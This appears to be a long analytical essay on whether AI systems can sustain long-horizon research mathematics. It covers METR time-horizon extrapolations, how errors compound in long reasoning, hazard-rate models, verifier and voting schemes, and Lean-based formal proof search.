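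Holmes and Schmitt also tested an idea from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers. In September 2025, Gowers proposed that as proofs get longer, an AI system's search for them slows down much more than a mathematician's. AI could then be far ahead on short problems and still fall behind on long ones. To test this, Holmes and Schmitt measured an AI system's effort as the number of tokens it generated per correct answer and fitted this relation:

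AI effort = a × (human time)ᵇ

Gowers's idea implies that b is greater than 1, but b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems tested, including the strongest. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long required only about four times as many tokens.

This is evidence against Gowers's idea, but only for problems that AI can already solve. The fit leaves out problems that a system failed more than half the time, where its search might have broken down. Holmes and Schmitt also suggest that AI may gain most of its advantage from fast programming and could still scale worse than humans at the mathematical thinking. They add that most Project Euler problems can be solved with standard tools, while research often requires new ones.

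### From an Olympiad problem to a working year

An Olympiad contestant has an average of 1.5 hours per problem. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 10.4 doublings of that time. Those doublings would take about 2.5 years at 89 days each, 3.5 years at four months each and 5.9 years at 207 days each. Reaching seven working years, or 14,000 hours, would take 13.2 doublings. The table starts from 1.5 hours in July 2025.

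| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | One working year | Seven working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days (Holmes and Schmitt, Project Euler) | 135 hours | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 67 hours | January 2028 | October 2028 |
| 4 months (close to METR's figure for models since 2023) | 24 hours | January 2029 | December 2029 |
| 207 days (Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025) | 8 hours | June 2031 | January 2033 |

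The starting point is an assumption, because solving five of six problems once does not establish a 50% horizon. However, it is close to the software horizons of mid-2025, which were two hours for o3 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5. The larger risk is extending the line so far beyond the data. Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend only to a working month of 167 hours, which they expected AI to reach between mid-2028 and mid-2031. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software industry, extends METR's trend to the same 2,000-hour year and presents its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast.

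Kwa writes in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that the trend might also bend upwards, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. But he calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught".

By November 2026, AI systems had produced results that many people would have placed in the last column. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, a lecture given in July, Williamson (2026) lists results on the unit distance, cycle double cover and Jacobian conjectures and describes them as the first solid evidence of AI progress on major open problems. His notes add later results, including one on the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI released on 8 September. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced in November.

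These results do not show that AI systems had reached a one-year horizon, which would mean succeeding on half of a set of year-long tasks. As with the Erdős problems, we cannot work out the success rate from the successes alone. A system with a much shorter horizon could solve some very long problems. If METR's curve held far beyond the lengths anyone has tested, with β still at 0.6, a system with a 67-hour horizon would solve about 5% of year-long tasks. With enough open problems to try, it could produce a steady supply of famous proofs. Under *constant hazard*, the assumption that a system is equally likely to fail in each unit of a task's length, the same system would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of solving each year-long task. On Project Euler, the two kinds of curve gave similar horizons, so results on short problems are a poor guide to which curve is right for long ones.

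### Years open and hours worked

Another possible reason for the early results is that some open problems have taken much less working time than their age suggests. Williamson notes that researchers often spend decades "working on and off" on a problem. A mathematician who works on a problem for 100 hours a year over 20 years has spent one working year on it.

Many problems have had far less attention than that. Scientific American describes the Erdős problems that language models helped to solve as "niche", and Signpost News quotes Kevin Buzzard as calling them "lowest-hanging fruit". If ten people each spent an afternoon on a problem over 50 years, their total effort was about one working week. An AI solution would then not be evidence of a 50-year horizon, though it would be impressive for other reasons.

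Researchers have better data on calendar time. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Its *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) plots a survival curve, the share of conjectures still unsolved a given number of years after someone posed them. The method can include unsolved conjectures by counting one posed in 1950 and still open in 2020, for example, as having lasted at least 70 years. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, although the project's headline figure is "about 100 years". A 117-year half-life gives an open conjecture about a 6% chance of being resolved in any given decade.

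If the exponential fit is right, a problem's age does not help predict when someone will solve it. A conjecture that has been open for a century has the same chance of being solved in the next decade as one posed last year. This is surprising, because mathematicians should solve the easy problems first and leave the hard ones. One possible explanation is that the number of mathematicians has grown greatly, which could keep the chance of a solution per year constant while the chance per hour of work falls.

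The sample is also biased, since it contains only conjectures that people remember. Bergal, the page's corresponding author, notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Especially hard conjectures may also be more notable. For both reasons, 117 years is a poor estimate for the thousands of ordinary questions that mathematicians leave open in their papers.

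Neglect does not explain why the most famous problems remain open. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and many of the best mathematicians have worked on it. Even with a full record of their hours, we could not tell how long a person would need to find and complete a working approach, because most of those hours went into approaches that failed.

### Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, and the reverse

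Even exact working hours would be a poor guide if AI systems and humans found different tasks hard. On METR's software tasks, difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI match fairly well, with human time accounting for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks, and he takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

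However, the same proportional increase in human time does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which AI systems had solved it, and let the effect of each doubling vary. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for an AI system to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

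The extrapolation to a working year assumes that tasks longer than those in METR's set will follow a straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume this. AI systems could move quickly from week-long to year-long tasks if difficulty hardly rises between them. But if difficulty rises steeply because long projects need new theory, the dates in the table are much too early.

Contest problems show that difficulty for AI can also rise faster than the time a person needs. In LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, Kwa estimated that the easy ones take a person about 8 minutes and the hard ones about 40, or five times as long. For AI, the difference in difficulty was as large as between METR tasks whose lengths differ by a factor of about 40. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. The same is true at the Olympiad, where contestants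 have the same average time for problem 1 and problem 6, but neither of the two gold-medal systems solved problem 6 in 2025.

Human time predicts difficulty for AI even less well on some other kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* mentions a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time completed only about 40% of them. In METR's comparison, the length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it.

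Mathematicians have had similar surprises in their own work. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that on two occasions GPT-5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, a problem that Gowers had already spent considerable time on. Williamson and his colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for good computer programs, to look for large hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube, inside a network of permutations. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that did this much better than their earlier ones. The mathematicians then needed several days to work out what the program was doing and turn it into a general construction.

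The length of the "hint sequence" a proof needs might track its difficulty for AI more closely than the time a human needs to find it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by nine mathematicians including Gowers, Litt and Tsimerman, considers this measure, which is roughly the number of successive hints that would lead a solver to the proof. A proof that depends on one unexpected connection might take people decades to find but need only a short sequence. The paper raises the possibility that AI cannot yet find proofs that need long sequences. But it points out that people find such proofs very difficult too, and it includes a bet that AI progress in mathematics will not plateau soon.

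### What a horizon for research mathematics would have to measure

Measuring a research horizon would require a list of problems fixed in advance, so that failures are counted as well as successes. It would also require the time a human needs to solve each one, which is unknown for unsolved problems. Mathematicians can record how long they have worked on an unsolved problem, but that gives only a minimum. If an AI system publishes a proof first, the human time may never be known, because anyone who tries the problem afterwards can read the solution.

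Failed attempts would matter much more in research than they do in METR's tests because they make up much of the data, as they did for Tsimerman under Sarnak. METR leaves them out because people often failed its tasks for irrelevant reasons. Kwa notes that the measured task lengths would increase if a failed attempt were treated as evidence that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted. The survival method that AI Impacts applied to years could account for failed attempts in research if mathematicians recorded their hours.

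Anyone measuring tasks by human time would also have to decide whose hours to count. When METR compared people fixing problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. That difference equals about two to four doublings, or seven months to a year at one doubling every 89 days. In mathematics, they would have to decide whether the time for André–Oort includes the eight months Tsimerman spent reading before he began.

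The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. For the same reason, adding up the hours of thousands of agents working in parallel, as on Navier–Stokes, does not give a time horizon.

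Human help makes the measurement even harder. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR has no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges, so its data cannot be used to answer this. In mathematics, the answer would determine how to count a proof that an AI system completed after an expert suggested the approach.

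The First Proof challenge already meets some of the requirements for such a measurement. Mathematicians submit problems from their own unpublished work, with proofs and comments on how hard they found each problem, and human referees grade the AI solutions. Williamson considers it probably the most comprehensive picture of AI's ability in research mathematics, but says it has not run long enough to support an extrapolation. If contributors also recorded their hours, including time spent on dead ends, the organisers could estimate a horizon, but only for problems that somebody had already chosen, stated and solved.

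## Do errors accumulate as reasoning gets longer?

Yann LeCun's argument that small errors make long answers unreliable depends on simple arithmetic. If each of n steps has probability p of being right, then all of them are right with probability

pⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, a task of 70 steps succeeds about half the time. At 99.9%, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, every step carries the same risk, nobody repairs a mistake, and the result needs every step. The last assumption fits mathematics better than most work, because a single false step can invalidate a proof. It fits a research programme less well, because much of the work goes into approaches that mathematicians later abandon, and a mistake there may waste months without affecting the final theorem.

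Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete at a success rate s:

n = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the model handle tasks ten times as long, yet a test of single steps would barely show the improvement from 99.9% to 99.99%. Time horizons can therefore grow fast even though errors compound, as long as error rates keep falling.

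### Is the risk of failure constant?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* applies the compounding argument to METR's software tasks, using minutes of human time instead of steps. Toby Ord's model assumes constant hazard, so an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of a task. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

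2^(−t/h)

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Only the total time matters, so an hour of work has the same chance of success whether we describe it as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks.

The model also predicts the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

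METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, whereas a constant hazard rate would make them about three times as long.

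The mismatch is larger for Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (the larger task set later raised this to 5.3 hours). Under a constant hazard, the first estimate implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled.

A mismatch in this direction means that Opus 4.5 fails more short tasks than we would expect from its 50% horizon if the hazard were constant, and that its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. If that pattern continues past the 50% horizon, the model also succeeds on more very long tasks than we would expect under a constant hazard.

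Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), gave up the constant-hazard model. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. This might happen if agents that misunderstand a task tend to fail early, while those that get past the start have usually found a workable approach. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model. Ord gives a typical value of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

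The table shows what several curves predict for an agent with Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The last column is for tasks that take a person ten times as long, or about 48 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 0.1% |
| METR's curve, with its average slope | 58 minutes | 12% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (typical agent) | 44 minutes | 6% |
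| Weibull, k = 0.37 (humans) | 14 minutes | 20% |

The measured 27 minutes falls between the typical agent and the humans. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, but its fitted value was similar to other agents'. This puzzled him, and he suspected there was too little data on any single model.

METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but they diverge widely outside the middle range. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. This matters for research mathematics because a proof that depends on 50 lemmas is correct only if every lemma is. If the lemmas are independent and equally reliable, each must have a 98.6% chance of being right for the whole proof to have a 50% chance.

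### Falling risk, or a mixture of tasks?

The hazard rate in METR's data can fall even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and the risk of failure is constant within each task. Its half-life is 10 minutes on hard tasks and 10 hours on easy ones. The agent would succeed on 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The risk appears much lower in the second hour than in the first only because almost all the successes at one hour come from easy tasks.

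Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, for people as well as AI. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have been about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. But the human data also combine people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

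Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the question cannot be answered from the curves alone. Most of METR's curves are compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how the tasks differ. Zhao therefore also uses METR's data on several attempts by each agent at the same task.

If an agent has a constant risk z of failing each minute on a task of t minutes, one attempt succeeds with probability e^(−zt). Two independent attempts both succeed with probability e^(−2zt), the same as one attempt at a task twice as long with the same risk. The task length at which two attempts both succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. It should be less than half if the risk falls as a task goes on, and more than half if the risk rises.

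Zhao estimates that requiring two successes instead of one reduces the median frontier model's horizon to about 76% of its ordinary length in METR's older data and about 70% in the newer data. These figures point towards rising risk. They also fit METR's finding that GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks near its horizon. If an agent usually gets the same result when it repeats a task, requiring a second success shortens the horizon only a little.

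None of Zhao's main analyses clearly supported a falling risk. Using only attempts from separate batches, Zhao found evidence of rising risk for all five frontier models in the older data, but for only three of five in the newer data. When Zhao kept only the newer tasks with measured human times, there was no clear result for any of the ten frontier models. The method assumes that tasks of every length contain the same mix of hard and easy ones, which cannot be verified from the data.

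The results could also be explained without errors accumulating, because the difficulty of a task for AI may grow faster than the time a person needs to do it. An agent might fail a long task because it can never do one of the steps, rather than because it made a mistake after hours of good work. Working more carefully would reduce mistakes but would not help if the agent lacks an idea that the step requires. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

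### Errors that make further errors more likely

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a very simple task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so the only challenge was to keep repeating these steps without mistakes.

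Almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a steady 99% accuracy at each step, a model's chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, so a model that started from a wrong total could still get credit for adding the next number correctly.

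To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when all these answers were correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. This decline comes from the length of the input, and a mathematician who needs a definition from hundreds of pages earlier would face the same kind of loss. The decline was smaller in larger models, and the largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct.

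Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in these large models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. The premise that errors are independent therefore fails, which makes long work harder than pⁿ implies.

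Self-conditioning disappeared in "thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. One possible reason is that the training rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation of the text. Another is that these models approached each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models without thinking.

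A model keeping a running total can treat each turn afresh because it only has to add one number correctly, even if the total it starts from is wrong. But when it uses an earlier lemma in a proof, it has to rely on what it wrote before, and if the lemma is false, careful reasoning from it can still lead to a false theorem.

Thinking also let models do much more in one turn. The team measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the risk of error was the same at every step, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

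Adding numbers in a dictionary is much easier than finding the next lemma, so these results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast for mathematics. But they are strong evidence against the claim that no language model can stay accurate over a long sequence. The mistakes that made Qwen3-32B fail within 15 turns had become very rare in the best models of 2025.

### Long puzzles and short programs

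A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested thinking models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

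"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts per model at each size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and collapsed to near zero for every model tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On the Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves. Giving them the solution algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were still well below their output limit.

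The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly. But it failed a version of the River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be together. It also made its first mistake earlier in the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks than with 10. If the risk of a mistake were the same on every move, the first mistake would come at about the same point on average in both.

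*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people have no solution, so every model scored zero on them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. The objection is clearly right about those puzzles, but it doesn't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

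For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen suggested that models were choosing to stop. In a replication, one model wrote that it would end its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a 12-disk solution. Most models failed well before that, so they had not run out of space, though they may have behaved as if they were about to.

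Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for a strong statistical conclusion.

The programs show that the models had the method, but Shojaee and colleagues had already found that models failed even when given it. Their results are therefore better evidence about carrying out a long procedure than about discovering one. Sinha and colleagues also found that models could have the exact procedure and still fail to repeat it correctly many times in a row.

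Mathematicians rarely carry out a procedure of this length by hand. They prove by induction that a rule works for every number of disks, which takes a few lines, and they leave long calculations to a computer. The number of steps, n in pⁿ, therefore depends partly on the method they choose. A good lemma can replace thousands of cases, and a program can do routine steps with almost no errors. A model that finds a short argument has far fewer steps to get right than one that works through every case. But finding that argument may be the hardest part, and neither the puzzles nor the running totals test whether a model can do it.

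### Failing differently each time

Errors can also change in kind as reasoning gets longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and includes variance if its answers change between attempts. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it measures how inconsistent a model's errors are, not how many it makes.

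Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were all more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. The same happened in software repair as agents took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the first result. Among attempts at the same question, however, the longer half was still more incoherent, though almost as accurate. These results are therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning causes more errors, but they suggest that errors become less predictable.

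Critics objected to the paper's interpretation and its terminology. The online post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. The pattern might then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticizes the paper for switching between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning. According to *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, the paper's author has since suggested a narrower term, close to "cross-sample error-consistency".

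Instructing a model to reason for longer had a different effect from natural variation in length between attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. They think this is probably because models with a larger budget go back and correct their mistakes more often. An attempt may also run long because it is already going badly.

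In mathematics, inconsistent errors are often easier to deal with than consistent ones, because a model that fails differently each time may succeed in one of many attempts. More attempts won't help if the model always makes the same wrong assumption. The mistake about categories that Emily Riehl found in every model she asked is an example of a consistent error.

Hägele and colleagues also showed that averaging reduces inconsistency. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, but bias stayed the same. But mathematicians cannot average proofs, so somebody has to pick out a correct one, if there is one.

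Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

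### What newer models still get wrong

Newer agents are better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 32 by a later model. The earlier model often repeated actions that had already failed, whereas the later one was much better at changing its approach. The assumption that agents don't repair their errors has therefore become less accurate. Agents still had trouble when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information themselves, and both conditions are common in research.

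The gap between occasional and dependable success has been more persistent. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, so models became reliable on longer tasks but the ratio between the two horizons stayed about the same. The gap may be wider for Opus 4.5, though Ord's warning about noise applies to any single model.

The experiments by Sinha, Shojaee, Hägele and their colleagues all used models from 2025 or earlier, and none tested proofs. The Olympiad provides some evidence about proofs. The error-free proofs that Alexander Wei described, some up to ten pages long, would be very unlikely if errors accumulated as quickly as they did in Qwen3-32B's running totals. But AI judges overrated two of Nvidia's Olympiad proofs, and the experiments could not detect that kind of failure.

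A gap in a proof can look like an ordinary step, so a model working on a research programme may build on a faulty result for weeks. If each lemma that a system accepts has an independent 95% chance of being correct, a proof that depends on 20 of them has only about a 36% chance of being sound.

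## Can checking keep a long argument sound?

Checking greatly reduces the work a long argument takes, because a system can redo one faulty step instead of starting again. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, the whole argument is right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 37,600 tries. Those tries would contain almost 3.8 million steps, and nobody would know which try had succeeded.

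A *verifier* is a person, model or program that checks a step or a proof and rejects faulty ones. Suppose a perfect verifier checks every step and the model retries each one until it passes. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time then needs about 111 attempts on average to finish a 100-step argument. The number of attempts grows in proportion to length, so 1,000 steps take about 1,111. Even a model with a 10% success rate would finish 100 steps in about 1,000 attempts. But if a step needs an idea the model never produces, retrying will not help.

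### Verifiers that make mistakes

Real verifiers sometimes accept a faulty step. Let p be the chance that the model gets a step right and a the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. If the verifier accepts every correct step, an accepted step is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) a)

The table shows the chance that every accepted step is correct when p is 90%, assuming that mistakes are independent.

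| Faulty steps the verifier accepts | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 89% |
| 1% | 89% | 33% |
| 5% | 57% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 33% | 0.002% |

A verifier that catches 95% of faulty steps would help with a short proof but would be nearly useless for an argument of 1,000 steps. Rejecting correct steps does less harm than accepting faulty ones. If a verifier never accepts a faulty step but rejects half of the correct ones, the 100-step argument takes 222 attempts instead of 111.

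False acceptance does the most damage on hard problems. If a model gets a step right only 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts, about half of the accepted attempts are wrong. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts, that share rises to five out of six. The same arithmetic applies to whole proofs of open problems, where nearly every attempt fails.

Repeated checks can help. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of faulty steps would together miss 0.1%. But checks by the same model may miss the same mistake for the same reason. Nvidia's AI judges still overrated two faulty Olympiad proofs after judging each attempt 16 times.

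### Criticising and revising in ordinary language

The simplest way to add a verifier is to ask a language model to criticise a proof written in ordinary language. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried this on the 2025 Olympiad problems. In their pipeline, a model wrote a proof and tried to improve it. The same model, with different instructions, then graded the proof strictly and listed its flaws, separating outright errors from steps with too little justification. The model revised the proof and graded it again. The pipeline accepted a proof only after it passed five checks in a row.

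Huang and Yang reported that this method solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. When they instead picked the best of 32 ordinary attempts, the models earned 21% to 38% of the marks. This suggests that the models could find and fix many of their own mistakes.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia (2026) applies a similar method to research problems, using the company's Gemini Deep Think model for each part. A generator writes a possible solution and a verifier looks for flaws. A reviser repairs small flaws and sends the new version back to the verifier. If the flaws are serious, the generator starts again. Aletheia can also search the web, which reduces the number of invented references, and it can stop without returning an answer.

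DeepMind's researchers found that a separate verification stage caught flaws the model had missed while generating the solution. On a set of open Erdős problems, however, most of the answers that Aletheia's verifier accepted were wrong. Even a good verifier can produce this result if correct attempts are rare enough.

### Splitting a task and voting on each piece

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses voting instead of a critic. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Models in the Apple experiments had begun to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves.

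Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh model call. The call received the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, but not the earlier history, which might contain mistakes. The program put the same question to several calls and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. It also threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these were signs the model had become confused.

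If each vote is independently right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of three votes gives an error about once in 970,000 moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 34%. A lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

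The system completed the whole puzzle without an error, using a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini. This is strong evidence that length alone does not put a task out of reach. But the puzzle suits voting unusually well, because the researchers supplied the method, each move depends only on the current position, and a program can tell at once whether two answers agree. Voting is harder to apply to mathematical proofs, since two correct proofs of a lemma may have no line in common.

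Voting also fails when most voters make the same mistake. A vote among the models that Emily Riehl asked about categories would have confirmed their shared error.

### Searching for a proof in Lean

A formal language can bring the rate of false acceptance close to zero. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, uses this check during the search for a proof as well as at the end.

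In Lean, a proof begins with a goal, the statement to prove. A command called a *tactic* changes the goal into one or more simpler goals. In a proof by induction over the whole numbers, for example, one tactic produces two goals, the starting case and the step from each number to the next. AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and estimates which goals look promising. Lean rejects invalid tactics and, after a valid one, returns the goals that remain. The search continues until no goals are left.

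To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and its successes became training data. A mistranslated problem could still be useful, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

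AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. Lean's checks prevented the system from building on an invalid step, but good steps were still hard to find, and some solutions took up to three days.

### Separate lemmas and a growing library

Mathematicians divide longer proofs into lemmas that different people or AI systems can prove separately, which requires reliable checking. Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers saw why in the Polymath Project, which Gowers started in 2009 to let anyone contribute to a proof online. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* reports that more participants meant more mistakes, and that a moderator had to check every contribution by hand.

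In November 2023, Tao tried again with Lean. He, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had just proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers with unusually few different pairwise sums. Yaël Dillies, a PhD student, drew up a plan that divided the proof into 13 sections, and Tao listed the definitions and lemmas to formalise in each. He broke the proof into lemmas of about five lines, compared with perhaps 20 in an ordinary paper. Volunteers claimed the lemmas one at a time. Tao didn't have to check the contributions, and by 28 November he expected to have more volunteers than tasks.

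AI systems can now do much of the volunteers' work. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its agent, Gauss, had formalised the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and bounds the error. Tao and Alex Kontorovich had proposed the project in January 2024, and their group had made partial progress over 18 months. Gauss finished it in three weeks, producing about 25,000 lines of Lean with more than 1,000 theorems and definitions. People still supplied the mathematical outline and expert guidance.

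A library of this kind gives an AI system a memory between sessions. A new session can use a lemma proved in an earlier one without revisiting its proof or the failed attempts behind it. A lemma that Lean has accepted is also much safer to build on than a written note from an earlier session, which may be wrong. This partly answers Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that models lose what they have learned when a session ends. It doesn't answer Steven Byrnes's deeper objection, because storing a theorem does not teach the model to think with an unfamiliar concept.

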